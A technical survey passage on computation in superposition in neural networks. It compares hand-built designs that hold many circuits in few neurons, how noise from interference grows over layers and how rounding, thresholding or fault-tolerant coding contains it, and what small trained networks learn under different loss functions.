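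Linsefors and Bushnaq ran the network once with each circuit active alone, then with 55,700 random pairs of active circuits and as many random triples. They measured the distance between the vector each circuit should carry and the vector they read off. When that distance reaches 1, the read-off is no better than guessing the average vector, which is zero.

They also worked out the errors in advance. For this network, their formula for the mean squared error of an active circuit after l rotations comes to

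0.0076 · (l − 1) · (9z − 8) + 0.033 · l · (z − 1).

Each nine is the squared length of the signal that an active circuit sends to its coordinate neurons. The vector contributes 1, and the added 2α contributes 2² + 2² = 8. When several circuits are active, most of the predicted interference therefore comes from the indicators rather than the vectors. When only one circuit is active, the common matrix transmits its signal exactly, leaving only the much smaller first term.

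### Predicted and measured errors

The table sets typical errors from this formula against the rotations at which the measured errors stayed below 1.

| Active circuits z | Predicted after rotation 1 | After rotation 3 | After rotation 5 | Average circuit better than guessing | Every circuit better than guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.17 | rotations 1 to 4 | rotations 1 and 2 |
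| 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.69 | rotations 1 to 3 | rotation 1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.96 | rotations 1 to 3 | none |

If the formula held throughout, the average circuit would do better than guessing in all fifteen cases. With one active circuit, the typical error after the fifth rotation would be 0.17, but the measured error was at least 1.

The predictions were good where errors were small, especially in the first layer with one active circuit. From the second layer onwards, they underestimated the errors more and more as they grew. The mean squared error should have grown by the same amount in each layer, but its growth accelerated, and this was clear from the third layer in crowded networks.

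Linsefors and Bushnaq couldn't derive the formula's term for interference that passes through the common weights, so they assumed that this interference follows the same formula as the rest and checked the assumption on made-up circuits. Their guess was off by as much as 50% when errors were large. This inaccuracy cannot explain the failure with one active circuit, because the guessed term is zero in that case.

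### How the network breaks down

Each active circuit should switch on 24 neurons, or 2.4% of the layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq counted the neurons that fired and found many more in the deeper layers. Noise had switched on neurons of idle circuits, and these let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. They call this a seizure and think it starts in the on-indicators of idle circuits.

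It starts so early because each neuron serves about 13 circuits and adds up their errors. With one circuit active, the indicator of an idle circuit is typically off by only about 0.06, well below the ¼ at which the step function starts to respond. But the neuron sums the doubled indicators of all 13 circuits, and by the usual random-walk estimate their combined error is about 0.4. The bias that should keep the neuron off is −½, so if the combined error follows a bell curve, roughly one idle indicator neuron in ten would already fire in the second layer.

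The indicators of active circuits stay accurate for longer. Both of their neurons are on and receive the same noise, which cancels when the next layer subtracts one from the other. Their measured error was zero in the early layers, until the seizure spread to these circuits too.

In the comments, Linsefors and Bushnaq's side put the safe range at Tw²/d² below about 0.004. The network with 557 circuits is above that range, at 0.0089. At a width of 1,000 and w = 4, the limit allows about 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. If the same cut-off held for larger networks, one with 10,000 neurons could hold about 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 without sharing, but Linsefors and Bushnaq had only a laptop for their experiments.

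They also tried a design specifically for rotations, and its errors looked similar, with a better constant. They expect that dedicated correction layers could keep the circuits working for many more layers, but they doubt that such a network could hold many more independent circuits.

### Protecting the on-indicators

The seizure begins when idle circuits switch on, so Gibson asked whether the indicators could be better protected. One proposal was to give each circuit more indicator neurons, in proportion to its width, and apply the step function to their average. A circuit of four neurons is too small for this, but in a circuit of a hundred, ten extra neurons would add only 10% to the width.

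Linsefors and Bushnaq's side replied that every indicator neuron already has six copies, and that the interval procedure runs out of suitable primes beyond six at this size. They agreed that a different division of neurons between indicators and vectors might work better. Gibson had hoped that the noise on the extra neurons would be independent, so that averaging would reduce it. In this construction the noise would not be independent, because a circuit occupies the same positions in every block and so has the same neighbours in each. The noise on the two indicator neurons cancels for the same reason. A designer would have to place the extra neurons separately to gain anything from averaging.

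Gibson's other proposal was to record which circuits are active at the start, before any noise has built up. The network could reserve some of its neurons for these indicators and copy them from layer to layer without recomputing them. The indicators would be stored in superposition, since using a separate neuron for each circuit would defeat the purpose of superposition. In the rotation task the set of active circuits never changes, so this would keep the indicators safe from a seizure elsewhere.

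Linsefors and Bushnaq had considered and rejected this because they wanted to test a general method. In a realistic network, the results of early layers determine which circuits the later layers use, and recomputing α in each layer stands in for this dependence. Gibson answered that an early record could still rule out most circuits. By the end of its first attention layer, GPT-2 small has a rough summary of the preceding 50 or so tokens, enough to indicate a text's subject and style. Such a record protects a network only if it never rules out a circuit the network later needs.

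### A network meant to have no intermediate error

Gibson's ping-pong network can carry continuous values exactly, without rounding them, because only one circuit is active and nothing else writes to the two blocks of neurons it uses.

The input has to identify both the sending and receiving blocks. The code for the receiving block only has to turn off the other blocks, so a binary address is enough. Each neuron receives a large negative input for every bit in which the address differs from its own block's address, which turns off every block except the addressed one. The code for the sending block supplies the circuit's biases, which can be any numbers, so it needs a separate entry for every block. Since the blocks swap roles at each step, the network also has to convert each code into the other form.

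Gibson tested an earlier version, in which both codes had one entry per block. The network had 1,024 neurons in 128 blocks of eight, plus 256 for the codes. Gibson assigned a random circuit of width 8 to each of the 128 × 128 = 16,384 combinations of sending and receiving block. If the circuits did not share neurons, 1,280 neurons would hold 160 of them.

With a binary address, the codes need only 128 + 7 neurons, for a total width of 1,159. The circuits then have about 88% as many weights and biases per layer as the network. By parameter count, there is therefore little room for improvement, as long as different weight settings give different behaviour.

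The test ran a single layer. A one-layer test would have shown almost nothing about the rotation network, because the idle circuits' weights first act on noise in the second layer. Gibson argues that one layer is enough here because its output has the same format as its input, so the next layer performs the same task. The argument is sound if the output is exact apart from rounding error. But Gibson added the binary address after the test, so the test did not cover the conversion between codes.

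A network needs L + 2 layers to run circuits of L layers, and the two extra layers, which load the input and unload the output, waste most of their weights. The eight input values pass through the same eight columns of the first weight matrix whichever circuit is active, and those columns make up less than 1% of the matrix. Gibson suspects that this waste is more than a quirk of the design and has asked for ways to avoid it, even impractical ones.

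### Whether a design should tolerate noise

Gibson's case against noisy designs rests on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch a small change in its input, which is usually very large. Linsefors and Bushnaq avoid the worst of this by assuming circuits that don't amplify errors while active and don't respond to them while idle. Their side's answer in the comments was that idle circuits switch on only if the errors get large enough, which a larger network with more copies can prevent. The rotation results don't contradict that answer, but at the sizes tested they support Gibson's case. The circuits themselves didn't amplify errors, but the noise changed which neurons were on, and this made the errors grow out of control.

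Gibson's design is exact only when one circuit is active, and the input must specify that circuit in advance. Thresholding also makes layers exact, and Shi and colleagues say this is why Adler and Shavit's layers can follow one another without accumulating error. That method allows several active features, but only on/off ones. Neither design can run several circuits with continuous values at once without error.

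A later exchange in the comments on Gibson's post raised a concern about the task. The designer chooses the input vector for each circuit, and could use it to include information about the circuit that the network's weights would otherwise have to store. One suggested remedy is to require that the vector contain only the circuit's input and a binary code for its number, which is 14 bits long for 16,384 circuits. Gibson's own codes are longer but contain no more information than that, so the concern is that other designs might look better than they are.

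Gibson instead prefers a network that is exactly right on nearly all inputs and fails badly on a few, and *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* is cited in the comments as an example. Its hand-built network has one layer and assigns each token a random set of neurons. The input is a weighted sum of the sets of a few chosen tokens, which the layer has to identify. The layer caps every neuron at a fixed value, so all neurons in the chosen tokens' sets end up equal and the rest stay at 0. A token counts as chosen if all of its neurons are on.

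A chosen token always passes this test, and another token passes only if all its neurons lie in the combined set. With 1,000 neurons, sets of ten and ten chosen tokens, the combined set covers at most a tenth of the layer. Each unchosen token therefore has a chance below one in ten billion of passing, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the test gives a wrong result on at most about one input in 100,000. The width needed grows only logarithmically as the failure rate falls, whereas making ordinary interference ten times smaller requires a hundred times the width.

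But the cap flattens only the upper end. Every neuron outside the combined set has to start at exactly 0, because a small positive error there is below the cap and passes through. A deep network of such layers would need a second flat region near 0, as in Adler and Shavit's threshold.

Hand-built networks from 2026 have also been shallow. In July, Bushnaq and co-workers challenged readers to set the weights of a multilayer perceptron by hand so that it memorises as many sequences as possible. The capacity of their own solutions grows in proportion to the number of weights, as in trained networks, but is smaller by a constant factor. These networks have one set of input weights and one set of output weights, so they do not test how errors grow with depth. In November, Linsefors (2026) drew on her work with toy models to argue, in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, that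 superposition in every part of a network would cause too much noise and that correcting the noise is probably not worthwhile.

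## What correction costs in width and depth

Superposition saves neurons, but every method of containing the noise reduces that saving by requiring extra neurons, extra layers or a limit on how much can be active at once. The table compares the constructions, ignoring constants, where m is the number of logic gates in one circuit layer. The first row is the single AND layer of Hänni and colleagues without correction, and the second adds their rounding layers. The third is the thresholding network of Adler and Shavit. The last two are Linsefors and Bushnaq's design and Gibson's design, both of which hold T small circuits of width w.

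| Method | What it computes | Active at once | Width | Layers | Error left over | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AND layer, uncorrected | every AND of m features | a fixed number s | Õ(√m) or Õ(m^⅔) | 1 | below a chosen ε, but grows when layers are stacked | all |
| Rounding layers | any sparse circuit with m gates per layer | s, below d^⅓ | Õ(m^⅔ · s²) | 2 per circuit layer | about √(s/d) | all but a negligible fraction |
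| Thresholding | any m chosen ANDs per layer | 2, or s at s · 2ˢ · log m times the width | √m · log m | a constant number per circuit layer | none on the neurons | all |
| Silent unused circuits | T unrelated circuits | z circuits | z · w · √T | no extra layers | grows as the square root of depth | all, by an estimate |
| Ping-pong blocks | T unrelated circuits | 1 circuit | w · √T, plus the codes | 2 extra in total | none | all |

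Adler and Shavit say only that each layer of ANDs takes a constant number of network layers. Each of their two resets takes two ReLU layers, so the total is four. A circuit 50 layers deep would take 200 layers with their thresholding, compared with 100 with rounding, 52 with ping-pong blocks and 50 with silent circuits.

### Whether correction changes the exponent

According to Hänni and colleagues, a single layer of width Õ(√m) can compute every AND of m features held in superposition, while a deep network with rounding layers needs width Õ(m^⅔ · s²). For a million features, ignoring s, constants and logarithms, those widths are 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. On these figures, correction multiplies the width by m^(1/6) and doubles the depth.

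The comparison probably understates the width a single layer needs, since the m^⅔ in the paper's abstract looks more reliable. Another of the paper's one-layer theorems, for shallow circuits, pairs a width of Õ(√m) with an error of Õ(m^−⅓). No network can achieve this for a circuit that copies its m inputs, because cross-talk at that width is at least about m^−¼, which is larger. A width of m^⅔ would give an error of m^−⅓. If the AND layer already needs m^⅔ neurons, then correction in this scheme doesn't change the exponent of m and adds only the second layer, some powers of s and some logarithms.

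Adler and Shavit's result is clearer, because their network corrects its values and still needs only about √m · log m neurons for m ANDs. This exceeds their lower bound of √(m log m) by a factor of √(log m), about four for a million ANDs. Correction therefore doesn't have to change the exponent of m in the width. The silent-circuit design supports the same conclusion for circuits that carry continuous values, since its width also grows as the square root of the number of circuits.

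The lower bound still grows as √(m log m) if the network may give wrong answers on any fixed fraction of the test inputs below one half. Running such a network on every test input still reveals which list of ANDs it computes, provided that the possible lists differ on enough inputs, so the weights need about as many bits as before. The bound assumes that the order of the outputs matters and that each weight holds a constant number of bits. Adler and Shavit's network meets the second condition on average, because its weights are small multiples of a single number and a short code can store them.

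The lower and upper bounds on width have the same exponent, but their constants can make them very different in practice. For a million ANDs, specifying the order of the outputs alone takes about 18.5 million bits, which two square matrices of eight-bit weights can hold at a width of about 1,100. For the upper bound, with codes of k = 40 neurons, the total interference from decompressing the inputs averages 4mk²/d², and keeping it below ¼ takes a width of 4k√m, or 160,000 neurons. The construction uses fewer neurons than there are ANDs only when m is above 16k², or about 26,000.

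The rounding layer needs even more ReLUs at this size. The strict condition for a single active feature, m < d^1.5/(18 ln d), requires about 375,000 neurons for a million features. Each neuron needs eight ReLUs, so the layer needs about three million.

### How far the two settings can be compared

Both constructions have their inputs and outputs in superposition, and a designer can adapt either one to any list of m ANDs. The lower bound therefore applies to both, and the exponents ½ and ⅔ measure the same quantity. But the rounding network keeps every read-off accurate enough for a later layer to use any weighted sum of features, while the thresholding network guarantees only the values of its neurons.

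They also differ in how they treat the number of active features. The rounding network pays a factor of s², while the thresholding network pays about s · 2ˢ once more than two features can be active. If constants and logarithms are ignored in both, thresholding needs the smaller width when

2ˢ/s < m^(1/6).

This holds only above about 10¹² gates per layer with ten active features and about 10²⁸ with twenty, so the better exponent helps extremely sparse circuits. No lower bound shows that the width must grow exponentially with s. Adler and Shavit's bound holds even with two active features, but it does not describe how the required width grows with s.

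The guarantees also differ, but this does not explain the gap between the exponents. Adler and Shavit test their random codes on every allowed input in advance, and the codes usually pass on the first attempt, so the width is the same with or without the test.

### The d^1.5 limit belongs to one design

The exponent ⅔ is equivalent to a limit of about d^1.5 features for a network of width d. Borobia and colleagues attribute this limit to the rounding layer's tolerance, about d^¼/√m for a fixed s, falling to the cross-talk floor, about 1/√d.

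At d = 10,000 the floor is 0.01. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the tolerance is 0.032 for 100,000 features, 0.01 for a million and 0.001 for 100 million. The tolerance equals the floor at a million features, which is d^1.5.

The calculation gives the range of sizes that the published proofs cover. To show that it limits all networks, someone would have to prove that every correcting layer of width d has the same limited tolerance and that every deep network must pass on read-offs with small errors. The second claim is false. Adler and Shavit's read-offs can be wrong by 1/log m, far more than the minimum error, and thresholding still restores the neurons exactly. Their network has width √m · log m, so a width of d handles about d²/log² d features, which exceeds d^1.5 when d is large enough.

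Borobia and colleagues leave a logarithmic factor unresolved between this capacity and the upper limit of d²/log d, and they assume a fixed s in the comparison. If s grows, the width of m^⅔ · s² gives a capacity of d^1.5/s³, so going from one active feature to ten divides the capacity by a thousand. The dependence on s may therefore matter more than the exponent of d in any network of practical size.

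### Reading every AND from one stored vector

The widths above come from proofs with loose constants, but the exact constants are known for a simpler task. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies one stored vector of width d that holds m on/off features along random directions, with s of the features on. For each pair of features, a separate read-out unit computes the AND by adding the two features' read-offs and comparing the total with a cut-off. Without interference, the total is 0, 1 or 2, so the natural cut-off is 1½.

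The required width of the vector depends on the standard of accuracy and on whether the cut-off stays at 1½ or moves to its best position. One standard requires the expected number of wrong ANDs to be close to zero. The other requires every AND to be right on almost every random draw of the directions and active features. The width formulas use λ₁ = √(2 ln s), which approximates the largest of s draws from a standard bell curve, and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − s)), which does the same for m − s draws. The table applies the formulas to s = 20 and m = 1,000,000, where λ₁ is 2.45 and λ₀ is 5.26.

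| Standard | Cut-off at 1½ | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no wrong ANDs on average | 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²) ≈ 5,400 | 2s(√2 · λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² ≈ 3,400 |
| No wrong AND on almost every draw | 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)² ≈ 4,700 | s(3λ₁ + λ₀)² ≈ 3,200 |

The formulas follow from the size of the worst error. Each read-off has a typical error of √(s/d). The pairs most likely to fail have one feature on and one off, and they fail if their two errors add up to more than ½. The largest error among the 20 active features is about λ₁ times the typical size, and the largest among the million inactive ones is about λ₀ times that size. Since the network computes the AND of every pair, some pair combines these two features. Every AND is right only if (λ₁ + λ₀) · √(s/d) is below ½, which gives the width of 4,700.

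Moving the cut-off helps because pairs with both features on are much safer. There are only 190 of them, and their worst combined error is about 2λ₁ · √(s/d). Li and colleagues divide the distance between 1 and 2 in proportion to the two worst errors, which puts the cut-off at about 1.61. The total distance of 1 must then cover (λ₁ + λ₀) + 2λ₁ typical errors, which gives the width of 3,200.

### Why a low average needs more width

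Keeping the average number of errors low is harder than having no errors on nearly every draw, because many pairs share a feature and their errors therefore occur together.

There are about 20 million pairs with one feature on and one off. The average number of wrong ANDs doesn't depend on whether the pairs' errors are related, so it is the same as if every pair had its own two independent errors. Among 20 million independent pairs, the largest combined error would be about 8.2 times the typical read-off error, with each feature contributing about 4.1. The actual network has only 20 active features, and the chance that any of them has an error that large is about one in 2,400. When one does, about twenty inactive features also have errors above 4.1, and the active feature produces a wrong AND with each of them. These rare draws raise the average, but almost every other draw is unaffected.

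Li and colleagues describe the difference geometrically. If each pair is a point whose coordinates are its two errors, 20 million independent pairs fill a disc, or a ball when a gate has more inputs. The actual pairs form a grid of 20 active errors by a million inactive ones, which fills a rectangle, or a box. A gate fails if its point lies beyond a diagonal line. The disc extends further towards this line than the corner of the rectangle does, 8.2 against 7.7 in the example, and the width depends on the square of this distance.

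At these sizes the average standard needs only 13% more width with the cut-off at 1½, and 8% more with the best cut-off. The gap is largest when inactive features vastly outnumber active ones, and it then approaches a factor of two for pairwise ANDs. In one simulation with 1,024 active features among about 10¹⁹³, all 4,096 draws were free of errors, although the expected number of wrong ANDs was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. This simulation was possible because only the few largest errors decide the outcome, so the program did not have to construct the directions.

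The formulas describe the limit of large s and m, and 20 active features is far from that limit. A more precise version of the two formulas for error-free draws puts the middle of the transition at about 3,300 neurons with the cut-off at 1½ and 1,900 with the best cut-off. In simulations with larger s, about 30% and 15% of draws were error-free at the corresponding points. The transition is therefore gradual, and 4,700 and 3,200 neurons are on its safe side. The position of the cut-off matters much more than the choice of standard. With 1,024 active features among about 10¹² and a width of roughly 370,000, the best cut-off gave no errors on 3,984 of 4,096 draws, while a cut-off of 1½ did so on only two.

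### What these thresholds leave out

The width in these results is only that of the stored vector. Each AND has its own read-out unit, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs, so the whole network is large. Li and colleagues also assume that each unit outputs exactly 0 or 1. Their thresholds therefore give the width needed to read a computation's inputs. They are not comparable to the widths of Hänni and colleagues or Adler and Shavit, whose layers have to write the results back into d neurons.

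Writing the results back is much more demanding. With 20 features on, 190 of the ANDs are on, and the next layer has to find them among 500 billion outputs. Li and colleagues give a width that is sufficient for later layers. It grows with the number of active values times the logarithm of the number of read-offs. With a cut-off of ½ for each stored AND, the sufficient width here is about 41,000 neurons. A deep circuit would keep only some of the ANDs, as the targeted AND layer does, because otherwise the number of active values would grow at every layer.

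Recovering all the features without error takes a width of s(λ₁ + λ₀)², or about 1,200, compared with 3,200 for reading their ANDs directly. A direct AND adds two noisy values before comparing the sum with a threshold, while a network that first resets each feature to 0 or 1 does its arithmetic on exact values. Resetting first would save width in the stored vector, but it would take a million threshold units, which a layer of width d does not have.

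All four thresholds assume that the active features are chosen at random. To work for every input, including those chosen by someone who knows the directions, a network needs a width that grows as s² log m instead of s log m. Storage requires roughly the same extra factor of s. At d = 10,000, for instance, someone who knows the directions could activate the 20 features out of a million that overlap most with one inactive feature. Each overlap would be about 0.043, and together they would give the inactive feature a readout of about 0.87.

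### How failures add up over many layers

In a network that resets its values, only the chance that some layer has failed outright grows with depth. If each layer fails with probability at most δ, the chance that at least one of L layers fails is at most Lδ, whether or not the failures are independent.

For the stored vector above, with a width of 4,700 and the cut-off at 1½, about 8% of draws have at least one wrong AND, by an estimate based on Li and colleagues' formulas for the read-off errors. Ten such layers, if independent, would all be right less than half the time. Because the tails of a bell curve fall quickly, increasing the width to about 7,800 reduces the failure rate to 0.01% per layer, so a hundred layers would fail at most 1% of the time. The required width grows with the logarithm of the depth, so a thousand layers with the same total failure rate would need a width of about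 8,600, only 10% more.

When continuous values are not reset, adding depth requires much more extra width. In the network of Linsefors and Bushnaq, the squared error of an active circuit is proportional to the number of layers and inversely proportional to the square of the width. Keeping the final error fixed therefore requires a width proportional to the square root of the depth. A network ten times deeper must be more than three times wider, compared with 10% wider when every layer resets its values. Silent circuits avoid the extra layers needed for correction, but the width required is practical only for moderately deep networks.

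### Computing with faulty parts

In 1956 John von Neumann proposed a way to compute reliably with parts that sometimes fail. He replaced each wire with a bundle of copies and had groups of copies vote after each step, using voting gates that could themselves fail. Repeating this construction at several levels makes the overall error as small as desired, provided that the parts fail less often than some threshold. With one arrangement of triple copies, that threshold is about 2.4%. To keep the total chance of failure to ε, a formula with N gates then needs N times a power of log(N/ε) unreliable gates, because each original gate can contribute only ε/N to the total.

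*Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) extended this to neural networks. Connections that drop out at random behave much like von Neumann's faulty gates, so bundles of copies can correct these failures if the network takes the median instead of a majority vote. Gaussian noise on a neuron's output is harder to correct, because averaging N copies reduces it only by a factor of √N, so reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε² copies. The paper avoids this with the grid code, modelled on cells in the mammalian cortex, which stores a number as its positions within several repeating cycles of different lengths. Like rounding and thresholding, the grid code works because the correct values come from a known discrete list.

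Averaging out random faults follows the same square law as interference, where a typical error of ε takes a width of about s/ε². Both kinds of network avoid this law with a step that is flat around the allowed values. Faulty parts fail at random, so repeated runs give independent results and voting helps, but interference is fixed by the weights and the input, so rerunning the network reproduces the same error. Extra copies help only if they have different neighbours. In the rotation network, for example, both neurons of an on-indicator received identical noise.

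Von Neumann's correction works below a threshold failure rate that does not depend on the size of the circuit. In a superposed network, the designer sets the noise by choosing how many features share the neurons, and a rounding layer tolerates less noise as features are added.

The two fields also measure overhead differently. Von Neumann's construction uses more gates than the original circuit, while a network in superposition uses fewer neurons than gates. Counting weights makes the comparison fairer. Adler and Shavit's network has about m log² m weights for m gates, so its overhead per gate is a power of log m, as in fault-tolerant circuits. The rounding network has about m^(4/3) · s⁴ weights, so its overhead per gate grows as m^(1/3) when s is fixed.

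## Whether small trained networks learn to suppress interference

In the constructions described so far, a designer chose weights that control noise. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower an error score called the loss, and none of the proofs guarantees that it finds a correcting layer. Several researchers have therefore trained small networks on artificial tasks and examined the resulting weights. Most of these networks have a single layer of neurons, so noise in the output doesn't affect any later layer. *Compressed Computation* (2025), for example, reports that a layer trained on the universal AND with exact inputs learned a dense circuit, whereas Linsefors and Bushnaq expect networks that suppress noise to use few neurons per circuit.

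### Adding noise to the inputs

To study the problem without training a deep network, Linsefors trained toy models with one computing layer. When she trained them on exact inputs, their circuits did not connect sparsely to the neurons. She then trained again with noise on the inputs, to imitate what a later layer receives, and each circuit connected to only a few neurons, as predicted. She concludes that an MLP probably has no entirely different way of filtering the noise.

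The evidence is thin. Linsefors described the experiment in a footnote in June 2025, without network sizes or error figures, and called it a work in progress. She also trained with squared error, which she thinks is probably the wrong loss for encouraging superposition. Squared error only slightly penalizes a network for placing two circuits on exactly the same neurons, and she doesn't count that as computing in superposition. She argues that a network has to avoid amplifying noise whatever its loss, so the result still provides weak evidence for the prediction.

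The sparse connections could also mean that the networks gave up on superposition and reserved a few neurons for each circuit they kept. Ruling this out would require knowing how many circuits the noisy networks still computed. Random input noise also only roughly imitates the noise in a deeper layer. In the hand-coded network, errors were much larger when circuits kept the same neighbours from layer to layer, and fresh random noise has no such pattern.

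Linsefors hoped to present a better experiment in a later post. The next post in the series, *Rotations in Superposition*, tests hand-coded weights instead and mentions only very early work on training small models to memorise. A fuller account of the noise experiment does not seem to have appeared.

### Squared error and fourth-power error

Linsefors's doubt about squared error has since gained support. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a layer of 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, and on average two inputs are nonzero at a time. They removed a side connection from an earlier version of the task because Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation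 in Superposition*, had traced networks' apparent success on that version to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets.

When trained on squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained it on the average fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, did the same, and the results barely varied across ten training runs with different random starting weights.

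The lower bound on cross-talk helps to explain the difference. Suppose that one feature is on with value 1 and the network outputs it at strength q. The error on that output is 1 − q. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the stray values on the other 99 outputs have a typical size of at least q/10. The two losses are then at least:

- squared error: (1 − q)² + 99 · (q/10)² ≈ (1 − q)² + q²
- fourth power: (1 − q)⁴ + 99 · (q/10)⁴ ≈ (1 − q)⁴ + q⁴/100

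The squared error is lowest at q = ½, where it equals ½. Ignoring half of the features also gives an average error of ½, since the error is 1 for each ignored feature and 0 for the others. Sharing neurons therefore does not reduce the error even at the best q, and when two features are on, shared neurons mix their values, which probably makes ignoring half of the features better. The fourth-power error is lowest at q ≈ 0.82, where it is about 0.0056, roughly 90 times smaller than the error from ignoring half of the features.

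The trained network came fairly close to this estimate. It output each active feature at about 0.81 of its true value, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half the features. The estimate assumes a single active feature and stray values of equal size, so a real network should reduce the loss by less than a factor of 90, and the close match in q may be partly luck.

### What the fourth-power network does about interference

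Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the network gives each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that fire when the feature is on. Each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. To check that the codewords identify the features, they took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. The second feature then had the strongest output for every pair they tested.

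The network limits interference in three ways. First, a feature's weights to neurons outside its codeword are slightly negative, about −0.02 compared with 0.34 inside it. An active feature therefore pushes the neurons outside its codeword just below zero, and the ReLU sets their output to zero. Linsefors and Bushnaq's silent circuits also rely on the ReLU zeroing negative inputs.

Second, the codewords overlap little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained weights with hand-designed codes described by three numbers, and random codes gave about 1.9 times the trained network's loss. After they swapped connections to reduce the overlaps and balanced the load on the neurons, the best code, which has five neurons per feature, came within 12% of the trained network's loss. By Linsefors and Bushnaq's counting argument, it is possible to choose 100 sets of five neurons from 50 so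 that no two sets share more than one neuron, but not 100 sets of six.

Third, the network outputs each active feature at 0.81 of its value, which also shrinks the leakage into the many inactive outputs. This lowers the loss in a final layer but would not help in a deep network, because the signal and the leakage shrink in the same proportion. If nothing rescaled the values, ten such layers would reduce a signal to about 12% of its size.

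All three methods limit the interference that the layer itself creates, but none removes errors that arrive with the input. The neurons have no biases, so halving every input exactly halves every output, and a stray input of 0.01 is scaled by the same factor as a true value of 1. The task requires this, because a true value of 0.01 should come out as 0.01. The slightly negative weights give little protection. With one feature fully on, they hold the neurons outside its codeword only about 0.02 below zero. If every input had a random error of typical size 0.02, the errors reaching one neuron would add up to about 0.022, and nearly a fifth of those neurons would fire. In the network that Linsefors and Bushnaq built by hand, the corresponding margin is ½.

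### Whether a later layer could read the result

A later layer can correct a feature only if it can still read that feature. Borobia and colleagues tested how the loss function affects this in 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons, all trained on one family of tasks. Under the best linear read-offs, the mean squared cross-talk was 18.6 to 32.3 times the lower bound in networks trained with squared error and 1.0002 times the bound in those trained with fourth-power error.

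They explain the difference by the features' leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the layer's capacity a feature receives. The leverages add up to d, the number of neurons. A feature with leverage h has a total squared cross-talk of at least 1/h − 1, so the sum over all features is lowest when they have equal leverage. With 100 features and 50 neurons, equal leverages of ½ give each feature a total of 1. If half the features had leverage 0.98 and the other half 0.02, the first half would have almost no cross-talk, and each feature in the second half would have a total of 49. The average would be 24.5 times the bound, within the range that Borobia and colleagues measured. Squared error probably produces such an uneven split when a network serves some features and neglects others.

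Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features must be active before some feature can't be detected with any weighted sum and cut-off. The number was 1 with squared error, and with fourth-power error it rose with width from 4.5 to 10.5. They had predicted 10.8 for the widest networks before training them, based on the three narrower widths. These numbers are for the worst case, in which the active features take the strengths that make detection hardest.

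Random directions also reach the lower bound without any training, so training with fourth-power error mostly preserves a property that training with squared error destroys. Fourth-power training does improve the worst case, but its advantage over an untrained code shrank from 42% to 18% over the same widths. The experiments show that the choice of loss determines whether a next layer would receive usable features. They did not test whether a layer can correct errors in the features it receives.

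### Training one layer to clean a noisy input

Vaintrob (2026), in *A Tale of Three Theories*, tested whether small trained networks learn to suppress interference. Each input consisted of on/off features, two or three of them on, with a small random error added to every feature. The layer had to output the exact 0s and 1s, the same task that Hänni and colleagues designed their rounding layer to do. The main network had 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons.

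Plain squared error fails here too. With two features on, a network that outputs 0 everywhere has a total squared error of only 2. The lower bound on cross-talk implies that linear read-offs of all 3,072 features at full strength would have an error of about 4, even if the input were exact. Vaintrob therefore re-balanced the loss to discourage networks from returning zero.

The neurons also used an unusual activation function, tanh³, instead of a ReLU. It is nearly flat around 0 and levels off at 1 and −1. If a neuron's total input should be 0 but is off by 0.1, its output is off by only about 0.001. At a total input of 1.5 the function returns 0.74, and raising the input by 0.1 adds only about 0.04. Each neuron therefore already rounded its input to some extent, and training only had to find weights that made good use of this.

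The learned weights are sparse. In one smaller model, each weight from a feature to a neuron was close to either 0 or 1.5 in size. All the nonzero weights into a neuron had the same sign, but which features a neuron received looked random. Because tanh³ is an odd function, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron changes nothing, so this code is equivalent to one with only positive weights. In that respect it resembles the codes of Adler and Shavit more than the random signs in the rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues. A neuron outputs 0.74 when one of its features is active. When two are active, its total is 3 and its output is 0.99, so the layer partly caps the sum, while Adler and Shavit's threshold caps it completely.

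When the layer had more neurons than features, each neuron handled at most one feature, and the weights converged to only five values. But in superposition, the weights scattered around their clusters. Vaintrob attributes this to frustration, a physics term for constraints that cannot all be satisfied at once. Here the features cannot all have perpendicular directions, and almost all random patterns work about equally well. Similarly, in the networks of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, a well-spread artificial code worked nearly as well as the learned one.

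This is the most direct evidence that training can find weights like those of a correcting layer, but Vaintrob calls the post preliminary, and it focuses on the pattern of the weights rather than on how much noise the layer removes. Using tanh³ also made the theory easier. A further experiment used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and a more common classification loss. The random sign pattern appeared again, but the weights formed linked groups that the simple theory does not describe.

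### Codes that other small networks learn

Other trained networks have learned parts of the hand-built designs. Shi and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which Adler and co-workers trained two-layer perceptrons on formulas made of a few pairwise ANDs. The trained networks contained output channels like those in Adler and Shavit's algorithm, which Adler and co-workers detected from the signs of the weights alone. If two features both have positive weights into the same group of neurons, that group can compute their AND. This evidence shows how the networks route inputs, not whether they suppress noise. In Adler and Shavit's algorithm, the threshold between layers limits the noise, and a network that produces its final answer immediately has little need for one.

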